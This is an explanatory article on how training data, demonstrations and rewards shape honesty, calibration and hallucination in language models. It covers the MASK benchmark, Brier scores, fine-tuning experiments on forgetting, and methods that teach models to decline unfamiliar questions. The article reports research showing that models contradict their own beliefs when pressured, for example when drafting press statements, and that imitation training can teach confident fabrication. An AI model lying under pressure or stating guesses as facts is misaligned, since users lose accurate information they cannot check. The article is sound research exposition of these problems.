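# How training data and demonstrations shape honesty and calibration in language models

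## What honesty and calibration mean for a language model, and how it is trained

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People often ask them questions whose answers they can't easily check, so it matters whether the answers are true (truthfulness), whether they match what the model has learned (honesty), and whether confident answers are usually right (calibration). Whether a model acquires these properties depends on the text it predicts in training, the example answers it copies, and the rewards its own answers earn. Honesty is particularly difficult to train because it depends on how the model's words relate to what it has learned, while most training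 scores depend only on the words.

### Truthfulness, honesty and belief

Suppose someone asks a model what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers that you will have seven years of bad luck. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for what AI systems assert, uses this superstition as an example of the misconceptions that GPT-3, an early large language model, repeated from human writing. The answer is not truthful, because it is false, but it is honest if the model has absorbed the superstition as fact and would give the same reply however one asked. If the model has learned that the superstition is false but repeats it because the user seems fond of it, the answer is neither truthful nor honest. If the model has absorbed the superstition as fact but denies it to please a sceptic, its answer is truthful but not honest.

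Truthfulness, then, means saying what is true, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty means saying what one believes, and not creating beliefs in others that one holds to be false; the second half covers true statements that a speaker picks in order to mislead. (People dispute where exactly honesty ends, which becomes a practical problem once someone tries to train for it.) For statements alone, *Truthful AI* puts the distinction in logical notation, with a third property for the accuracy of the beliefs themselves:

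$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$
$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

An honest system with only true beliefs is also truthful. A system that never says anything counts as both truthful and honest, whatever it believes, so any sensible test also measures how many questions the model answers.

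The same distinction applies to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as knowledge. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model whose training texts named Abraham Lincoln as the first American president. If the model repeats this, its answer is false but honest. If it has learned nothing about who the first president was and makes up a name, it is being dishonest, because it claims knowledge it lacks.

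A test that compares answers with the facts cannot distinguish these cases. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to do so by asking each model about the same fact neutrally and then in a setting that gave it a reason to lie, such as drafting a press statement. They counted a lie when the pressured statement contradicted the neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The prompts were built to provoke lies and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the lying rates are little evidence of how often models lie in ordinary use today. The opposite correlations are still good evidence that measuring accuracy is not a substitute for measuring honesty.

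All this assumes that someone can find out what a model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that developers cannot directly access the beliefs of a system they cannot interpret, so the training objective cannot directly depend on those beliefs. Anyone who wants to test or train honesty therefore needs a proxy for the model's beliefs.

One behavioural stand-in for belief is an answer that stays the same across rewordings and repeated samples. Ren and colleagues asked each neutral question three times, added two indirect questions where the answer was yes or no, and recorded "no belief" if the replies disagreed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different prompts to models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science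 experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at given odds. They fitted one degree of belief per case and checked whether the number inferred from some responses predicted the others. For capable models it ranked the held-out responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%; for weak models it did much worse. In the best models, one plainly stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. These results are decent support for the behavioural stand-in, at least for yes-or-no matters in a single exchange. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

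The other stand-in comes from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read from these activations whether a statement is true. *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats a long-standing warning that a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that internal representations of factuality reorganise to fit whatever role the model is playing. The two stand-ins can also disagree about the same question. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a case where the activations identify the right answer perfectly but the model almost never produces it, even over many attempts. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors, including probes,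 cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. In most experiments on training, "the model knows this" therefore means that the model consistently gets it right when nothing pushes it towards a different answer.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 30 percentage points, and the model is overconfident. When a model uses many levels of confidence, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin and take the weighted average, which is called the expected calibration error (ECE).

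The Brier score works answer by answer. With $p_i$ for the stated probability and $y_i$ for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong),

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

A lower score is better. In the example, each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the total is $6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81 = 3.30$ and the score, averaged over the ten answers, is 0.33. Stating 50% confidence for all ten would have given a better score of 0.25.

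What makes the score useful for training is a small piece of algebra. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the speaker states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The speaker controls only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$. So the speaker does best by stating the true probability, and a score with that property is called a proper scoring rule. For the ten answers, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.24, which add up to the 0.33 above.

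Calibration is a weaker virtue than it sounds. Compare three ways of stating confidence in the same ten answers:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six right answers, 10% on the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. The model in the bottom row is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always states 60% and 1 for the model in the bottom row.

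A model's confidence can be measured by the number it writes down, the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, or the share of repeated samples that agree, and these measures can differ. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested written confidence by giving 15 models 200 four-option questions, a quarter of them unknowable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time earns a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The question set is small, and I would not rely on the paper's claim that its most accurate model is not its best calibrated one, since the two models' scores are equal to three decimals.

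Yang and colleagues point out that good calibration is also not the same as honesty, because calibration compares stated confidence with how often the model is right, while honesty compares it with what the model itself knows. A model that is sure of the mirror superstition and states it with 95% confidence is honest but badly calibrated on that point. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but it is withholding information if its activations separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

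### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the token that actually came next and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. This logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, so the best policy is to match the real frequencies. They are frequencies in text, however. Where a passage on broken mirrors ends in bad luck, the loss favours predicting bad luck, and neither the truth of the passage nor anything the model might know to the contrary enters the calculation.

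The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write example responses (demonstrations) and the model learns to reproduce them under the same loss. If the writer knew an answer that the model has not learned, the loss still pushes the model towards asserting it.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes those with higher scores more likely. When the scores come from human ratings, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. A rater who knows the subject can catch a false statement, but even that rater can't tell from a correct, fluent answer whether the model knew it or guessed. *BaseCal* (2026) notes that models are often overconfident after the training stages that follow pretraining.

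For mathematics and code, developers can replace the raters with a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. The score then depends on correctness, so it rewards truthfulness. It does not distinguish a lucky guess from a derivation, or a sincere mistake from a fabrication. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines the proposal to train for honesty by rewarding true answers, and proves that true and honest answers are guaranteed to coincide only under certain conditions.

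To account for a model's knowledge in training, developers can sample many answers to the same question, use the share of correct ones to estimate whether the model knows the answer, and build examples or rewards from that estimate. Yang and colleagues explain that this extra work is necessary because human judges can decide whether a response is harmful, but models differ in what they know.

### How well calibrated pretrained models are

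The standard historical reference is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. The largest models' probabilities came close to their success rates across several large question sets, even on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt, but it also depended on the question format. Comparing four concrete options is easier than judging whether any of them is right, and when "none of the above" replaced one option, accuracy and calibration both fell because even the largest model avoided that choice.

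Open-ended answers are harder to assess, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

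Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the pretraining loss. If a model gives 70% probability to its top answer across questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would lower the loss, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains, but they assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds these improvements. The model must also be able to predict, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed. It usually cannot do this for mathematics problems that it works through step by step, and calibration did break down on them.

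If this account is right, supervised fine-tuning should damage calibration less than training on preferences, because it keeps the same kind of loss. This was true in one family of Mistral models, where the fine-tuned version stayed fairly well calibrated but a version with further training on preference comparisons did not. Other evidence is more mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated, but that flattening the models' probabilities by one fixed amount largely repaired the problem. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-following versions on 500 samples from one dataset, and found that the instruction-following version was worse calibrated in five pairs and better calibrated in three.

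Kadavath and colleagues also asked whether a model can predict, before answering, that it will get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. The predictions separated success from failure well on new trivia questions (AUROC 0.86), but barely did so on a task of completing passages from stories (0.61). The model might have done well on trivia by learning which questions are hard for anyone, so the researchers took two models of similar ability with different pretraining data and had each predict both its own successes and the other's. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own, which suggests some self-knowledge mixed with a good deal of general knowledge about which questions are difficult.

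## Demonstrations by people who know more than the model

Pretrained models are often well calibrated on short answers, but supervised fine-tuning can teach them to state guesses as facts. People who write demonstrations know things the model has not learned, and the model learns to write as if it knew them too. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) credits this idea to several writers, the earliest being Leo Gao in 2021. The argument concerns behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce an expert's recorded behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to text.

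### Why copying an expert leads to guessing

Suppose a biographer answers questions about birthdays and always gives the right date. What she writes, $x$, depends on a fact $h$, the person's real birthday, which she has looked up and the model has never seen. The model can't take $h$ into account, so the closest it can get to her behaviour is an average over every birthday it considers possible:

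$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability that the model gives to birthday $h$, and $P(x \mid h)$ is the probability that the biographer would write $x$ if the birthday were $h$. If the model has learned nothing about an obscure botanist, $P(h)$ is 1/365 for every day of the year. The biographer writes "He was born on 14 March" if and only if that is the botanist's birthday, so $P(x \mid h)$ is 1 for 14 March and 0 for every other day. The sum is therefore 1/365, and it is the same for each of the other 364 dates. "I don't know" gets zero, because the biographer never writes it.

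A model that samples from these probabilities in effect picks a birthday at random and then writes what the biographer would have written if she had found that date in an archive. The reader sees a sentence like "He was born on 14 March", but a date picked this way is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The model's probabilities are still perfectly calibrated, since it gives each date a 1/365 chance and each date is right that often, but its answer leaves that number out. If a reader takes the flat statement as 100% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.997, where 1 is the worst possible. If the model named the same date and added that it had a 1 in 365 chance of being right, it would score 0.003. A reader can't tell from a single answer that the model is unsure, but could find out by asking the question 50 times and seeing that the dates differ, which is how Nakkiran and colleagues measured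 confidence.

Further training on the biographer's answers does not teach the model to hedge. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, its average loss is $\ln 365 \approx 5.90$. Moving half of that probability to "I don't know" would raise the loss to $\ln 730 \approx 6.59$, because that answer never appears in the demonstrations.

The guess also affects the rest of the answer. Once the model has written "14 March", Bayes' rule gives

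$$P(h = \text{14 March} \mid x) = \frac{1 \times 1/365}{1/365} = 1.$$

The biographer writes that birth date only when it is correct, so a model that imitates her accurately has to treat it as true. If she tends to add star signs, the model will then write "Pisces" with near certainty.

Having the expert sometimes admit ignorance helps only a little. Suppose she doesn't know 5% of the birthdays she is asked about and the model doesn't know 40% of them. If the model can't predict which ones she would miss, it will write "I don't know" 5% of the time, matching her rate of ignorance rather than its own. Developers could try to put everything she knew into the prompt, but people rely on a great deal of knowledge without noticing it, and the model will guess at anything left out without indicating that it is guessing.

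The same problem arises when the expert and the model have the same information but the expert is better at working things out. If she is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model that copies her will use one just as rarely and get more sums wrong than she does.

A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes the opposite error. If the biographer says she doesn't know a birthday that the model has learned, the model learns to say it doesn't know the date. This is usually less dangerous than inventing dates, but it is still dishonest, and it can lead developers to underestimate the model. Both errors can occur in one model, for instance if its demonstrators know more than it does about medicine and less about film. A larger model would make each error more or less often, but training would still fit its confidence to the demonstrator's knowledge. The model's copies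 of the biographer's honest answers are dishonest, so copying an honest person's words may not make a model honest.

### Schulman's and Goldberg's versions

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chat assistants in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he described a model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training data, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into answers. If a demonstration answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi" and the model already has that fact, the model learns to give correct answers from the facts it has. If a demonstration gives "Solo" as the title of the film about Han Solo, but the film wasn't in the training data, the model learns to produce an answer without having the fact. Both demonstrations are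 true, and the people who write them usually can't tell which case applies because they don't know which facts the model has.

Schulman thought that copying another model would cause the same trouble. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca project, would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more, because they have fewer facts to draw on.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a note that the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote the same month as the talk, works through the argument and limits it to questions that the model must answer from memory. Demonstrations work well for summarising or translating a text in the prompt, because the writer and the model have the same material. If the model does not know the demonstrated answer to a question from memory, Goldberg argues, it may memorise that one question and answer.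 This does no harm but is of little use, since developers want the model to handle questions outside the training set. Or the model may generalise and learn to make something up. Goldberg says that such training "teaches the model to lie", which fits the definition of dishonesty used here.

Both men concluded that models need reinforcement learning, where made-up answers tend to score badly. Goldberg says his argument "provably holds" but gives no proof. Experiments would have to show whether a model generalises in the harmful way.

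One reader of Goldberg's note objected that when OpenAI tested InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the version trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than the base model or the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that its advantage over the main reinforcement-learning version held only for the largest model. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence against Goldberg, because OpenAI measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where he expects demonstrations to work.

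The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a demonstration might teach the model a new fact instead of teaching it to guess. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, as pretraining does, so a demonstration about Han Solo might teach the model that the film is called *Solo*.

### The first controlled test

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues first had to find out what a model knew. They used a pretrained Google model, PaLM 2-S, and a set of questions that other researchers had built from Wikidata, a database of facts such as where a town is or who founded a company. They asked the model each question using ten different prompts and collected 170 answers per question. If none of the 170 was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted the other facts by whether the model's most probable answer was right for all ten prompts, some or none.

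They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Accuracy on new test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and then fell as the model learned the rest. When half the facts in the set were unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

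Sets made up of a single kind of fact show where the losses occurred:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on the best-known facts, best stopping point | Accuracy on the best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
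| Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right (unknown) | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got almost half of its best-known facts wrong. The most useful examples were facts that the model sometimes got right, so developers who keep only the easiest facts discard them.

Across all the mixtures, a straight line described the damage fairly well:

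$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to reproduce ($R^2 = 0.86$). Learning all the unknown facts in a half-unknown set therefore costs about 4 percentage points, close to the drop from 43.0 to 38.8.

Developers can avoid most of this loss by stopping early or removing the unknown examples. At the best stopping point, removing them made almost no difference, because the model had hardly learned them yet. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied this lesson to Llama 3 by matching the fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which, as the birthday example would suggest, demonstrations from a model that could look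 things up made the trained model less factual than demonstrations from an ordinary pretrained model.

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew. Their main evidence was that the damage spread to seven kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar towns are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. But a habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain the last row of the table, because a model that knows where Paris is should still say France, even if it guesses freely about other places.

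### Forgetting facts it already knew

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, proposed that the model was forgetting. They sorted facts by the same method, but used only those that the model always got right and those that it never got right. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts that it had always got right before the fine-tuning.

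Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% in the first pass or two, while the model learned the question format. As the model then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. When the researchers left out the unknown facts and kept everything else the same, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 points. Accuracy fell further on facts the small model had known less firmly, from about 64% to 43%.

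The researchers then tried to prevent the loss. One method was to update only the model's attention layers, which move information between words, and freeze its feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of its factual memory. That protected the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. The other method, self-distillation, let it learn both. The researchers trained the model once through the known facts, saved a frozen copy, and then continued training on all 16,000 facts with a modified loss:

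$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the demonstrated answer. $L_{\text{distill}}$ grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. The model can still learn that a particular town is in Greece, but shifting its other predictions increases the loss.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
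|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown facts, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation thus reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that limited changes to the parameters themselves reduced the loss much less, and the best of them kept 83% of the held-out facts. Training on known facts alone also lowered accuracy on facts that the model recalled only occasionally, from roughly 16% to below 5%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the full mixture left it near 14%.

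Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset, where facts appear only in passing. Factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. But the peak came partway through training, and ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy only 2.6 points lower than before training, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. This is weak evidence that realistic data harms factual accuracy, at least in a short training run on a small model.

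### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. Every demonstration gives an answer, so the model may copy this and answer even when it lacks the relevant facts. It may have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things, because the model represents them in similar ways.

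To distinguish between these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They reasoned that if the cause were a copied habit, both kinds should do equal damage, since both were equally new to the model. If the cause were capacity, the damage should depend on how many facts the model had to store.

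The model learned every invented fact of both kinds. Learning a million facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. The researchers also tested names in which they had replaced one or two of the realistic parts with random characters. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting increased with resemblance to real names, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 3.8 for names with two parts replaced, 7.2 for names with one part replaced, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of forgetting, at least for this model, because it stored a million arbitrary facts with little loss.

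Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's memory as a table that links a vector $k$ for each place to a vector $u$ for each country. One training step on a new place $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan too, in proportion to the similarity between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan. With enough such steps, Greece can overtake Italy. A fact survives longer if its correct answer started with a large lead, which fits the heavier losses among less firmly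 known facts.

In the theory, forgetting after training on many new facts increases with $S_h = \sum_j \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$, the total squared similarity between the new places and the old one. The researchers claim only that this predicts which conditions cause more forgetting. It does so when the number of facts is fixed, but does worse when the number varies. The random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities in the model's last layer, so a million of them give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while ten thousand realistic names can't give more than 10,000. The theory therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but in the experiments they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with about 10 for the names. Either the measured similarities are not the ones that matter or the theory leaves something out.

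Independent work supports the general idea of interference. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models had lost much of what they knew about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in helped only partly. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a tiny network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour on a simple memory task. This suggests that fine-tuning damaged the stored facts themselves.

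The case against a copied habit is less complete. Kaplan and colleagues assume that a habit would spread equally from realistic names and random identifiers, but a model could learn to guess about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and behave as before with ordinary names. They also tested only one kind of question in these experiments, where a place is the subject and a country is the answer, so their results don't explain the damage to unrelated questions that Gekhman and colleagues found. The damage was smaller on those questions (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3), which is consistent with interference that weakens with distance, but a habit that spreads imperfectly would give the same result.

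### Guesses about things it never knew

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination more narrowly than usual, as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their tests therefore can't detect the failure in the birthday example, where the model never knew the date. A model could learn a million random identifiers, keep all its old facts, and still confidently name a country for every invented town a user asked about. Self-distillation might not prevent this, because it keeps the model close to an earlier copy that was trained only on questions with confident answers. These experiments leave open whether demonstrations teach a model to guess about things it has never known.

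Pretraining can also produce such guesses. Zucchet and colleagues also asked their models about people who appeared nowhere in the training data. Early in training, the models spread their probability over dates and places according to how common they were, as a well-calibrated model would. But as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, before any fine-tuning, they became overconfident about people absent from the data too, though less confident than about people they had learned about. A likely reason is that every person in the training data appeared many times, so overconfidence about new people never increased the loss. Ordinary web text mentions many people only once, which may be part of why larger pretrained models are better calibrated than these small ones.

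To find out what demonstrations add, researchers need to ask the model about facts it never knew and give it a real chance to say it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues partly did this by keeping the unknown questions in the training set and changing their answers to "I don't know".

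## Examples that teach a model to say "I don't know"

Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions in the training set changes how a model later responds to other unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* by training copies of one model on data that differed mainly in the answers to unfamiliar questions, which the pretrained model tended to get wrong.

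### A blind guess learned from unfamiliar examples

When a model trains on a familiar question, it can reduce its loss by linking the question to an answer it already has. An unfamiliar question offers no such link, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer these questions usually get. The best single guess for all of them is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i),$$

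where $s_i$ is the target answer (or the reward function) for example $i$ and $L$ is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply the mix of target answers on the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess" because it does not depend on the question, and they predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, using MMLU, which has exam questions with four lettered options, and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short answers. For MMLU, they trained one model on questions whose target letters were spread evenly over A to D. For a second model, they did this only with familiar questions, and the target for unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions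 became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

On TriviaQA, the researchers measured unfamiliarity by counting the pretrained model's wrong answers in 12 samples, and then compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
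| Correct answers throughout | More wrong answers |
| Correct answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" answers, but unrelated to familiarity | No change in how often it declined |

The bottom row is the important control. It shows that to learn when to decline, a model has to see "I don't know" on the questions that this particular model can't answer, and that seeing the phrase often is not enough.

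These results help answer whether demonstrations teach a model to guess about things it never knew, which the forgetting experiments left open. Kang and colleagues changed such guesses by changing the demonstrations, but they did not show that demonstrations create the guessing. The pretrained model already answered the unfamiliar questions wrongly, which is how the researchers identified them as unfamiliar. It kept guessing after training on correct answers, but said "I don't know" instead after training on demonstrations with that response.

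### Long answers

A biography is harder to relabel than a trivia question, because the model may have learned where someone was born but not what she did afterwards. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that estimated how many facts in a text were true or false. But a reward model also has limited knowledge. In a separate test, they trained reward models on data in which every unfamiliar statement was true, and these models then rated unfamiliar false statements as true.

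To avoid this, they used Llama 2 7B both to write the reward model's training texts and as the base for the reward model itself. An automated fact-checker gave each text 2 points per true fact and subtracted 3 per false one. Because the writer and the reward model had the same knowledge, texts on subjects unfamiliar to the reward model tended to contain many errors and score low, so it learned to give low scores to unfamiliar material. For comparison, they trained another reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which could write correctly about subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2.

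| Task | Share of facts true, supervised fine-tuning only | With the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | With the reward model trained on Llama's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The improvement over supervised fine-tuning came from fewer false facts, with no loss of true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the more cautious reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

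### How to build the examples

For short answers, developers can find out which questions a model can't answer and rewrite the targets automatically. Yang and colleagues did this for Llama 2 Chat 13B in four steps:

1. Ask the model each question 10 times and record the share of correct answers.
2. Class the question as known if that share reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.1, and as unknown otherwise.
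3. For a known question, use one of the model's own correct answers as the target. For an unknown question, use an apology for not being able to answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on these targets. They used 8,000 TriviaQA questions, drawn from a pool with equal numbers that the model got right and wrong, so that it would not learn to decline too often or too seldom.

They also tried two variants that keep more of the information from the samples. One adds a hedge to the known answers, such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but". The other turns every sample into a training example, so a question the model gets right three times out of ten appears three times with a correct answer and seven times with an apology.

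In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues used a simpler version, which *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes as broadly adopted. They asked the model each question once and compared its reply with the answer key. Each training target was the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This teaches the model to express doubt, but also to produce facts it doesn't know, so it may carry the risk of forgetting described earlier.

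The four steps above use an answer key to check whether an answer is true, not whether the model believes it. If a model is sure that a broken mirror brings bad luck, the steps will train it to say that it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues accept this because they assume that wrong answers to trivia questions are more often made up than sincerely believed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting questions without the key. They sampled 10 answers and computed their entropy,

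$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples giving answer $j$. Ten identical answers give 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. They labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure". By this measure the mirror superstition counts as something the model is sure of, although the target still gives the correct answer. Models trained this way ranked their right answers above their wrong ones better than models trained with the key in 8 of 12 comparisons. A label closer to belief therefore seems to cost little, but the fixed half is arbitrary, since it marks as many questions "unsure" for a model that knows nearly everything as for one that knows very little.

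### Prudence and over-conservativeness

To find out whether a model declines the right questions, Yang and colleagues compare its answers before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model that never declined before fine-tuning gives these results on 100 questions:

| Before fine-tuning | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | "I don't know" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (60) | 51 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong (40) | 4 | 9 | 27 |

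The prudence score is the share of questions the model now declines out of those it got right neither before nor after training. The over-conservativeness score is the share it now declines out of those it used to get right.

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{27}{27+9} = 0.75, \qquad \text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{6}{51+3+6} = 0.10$$

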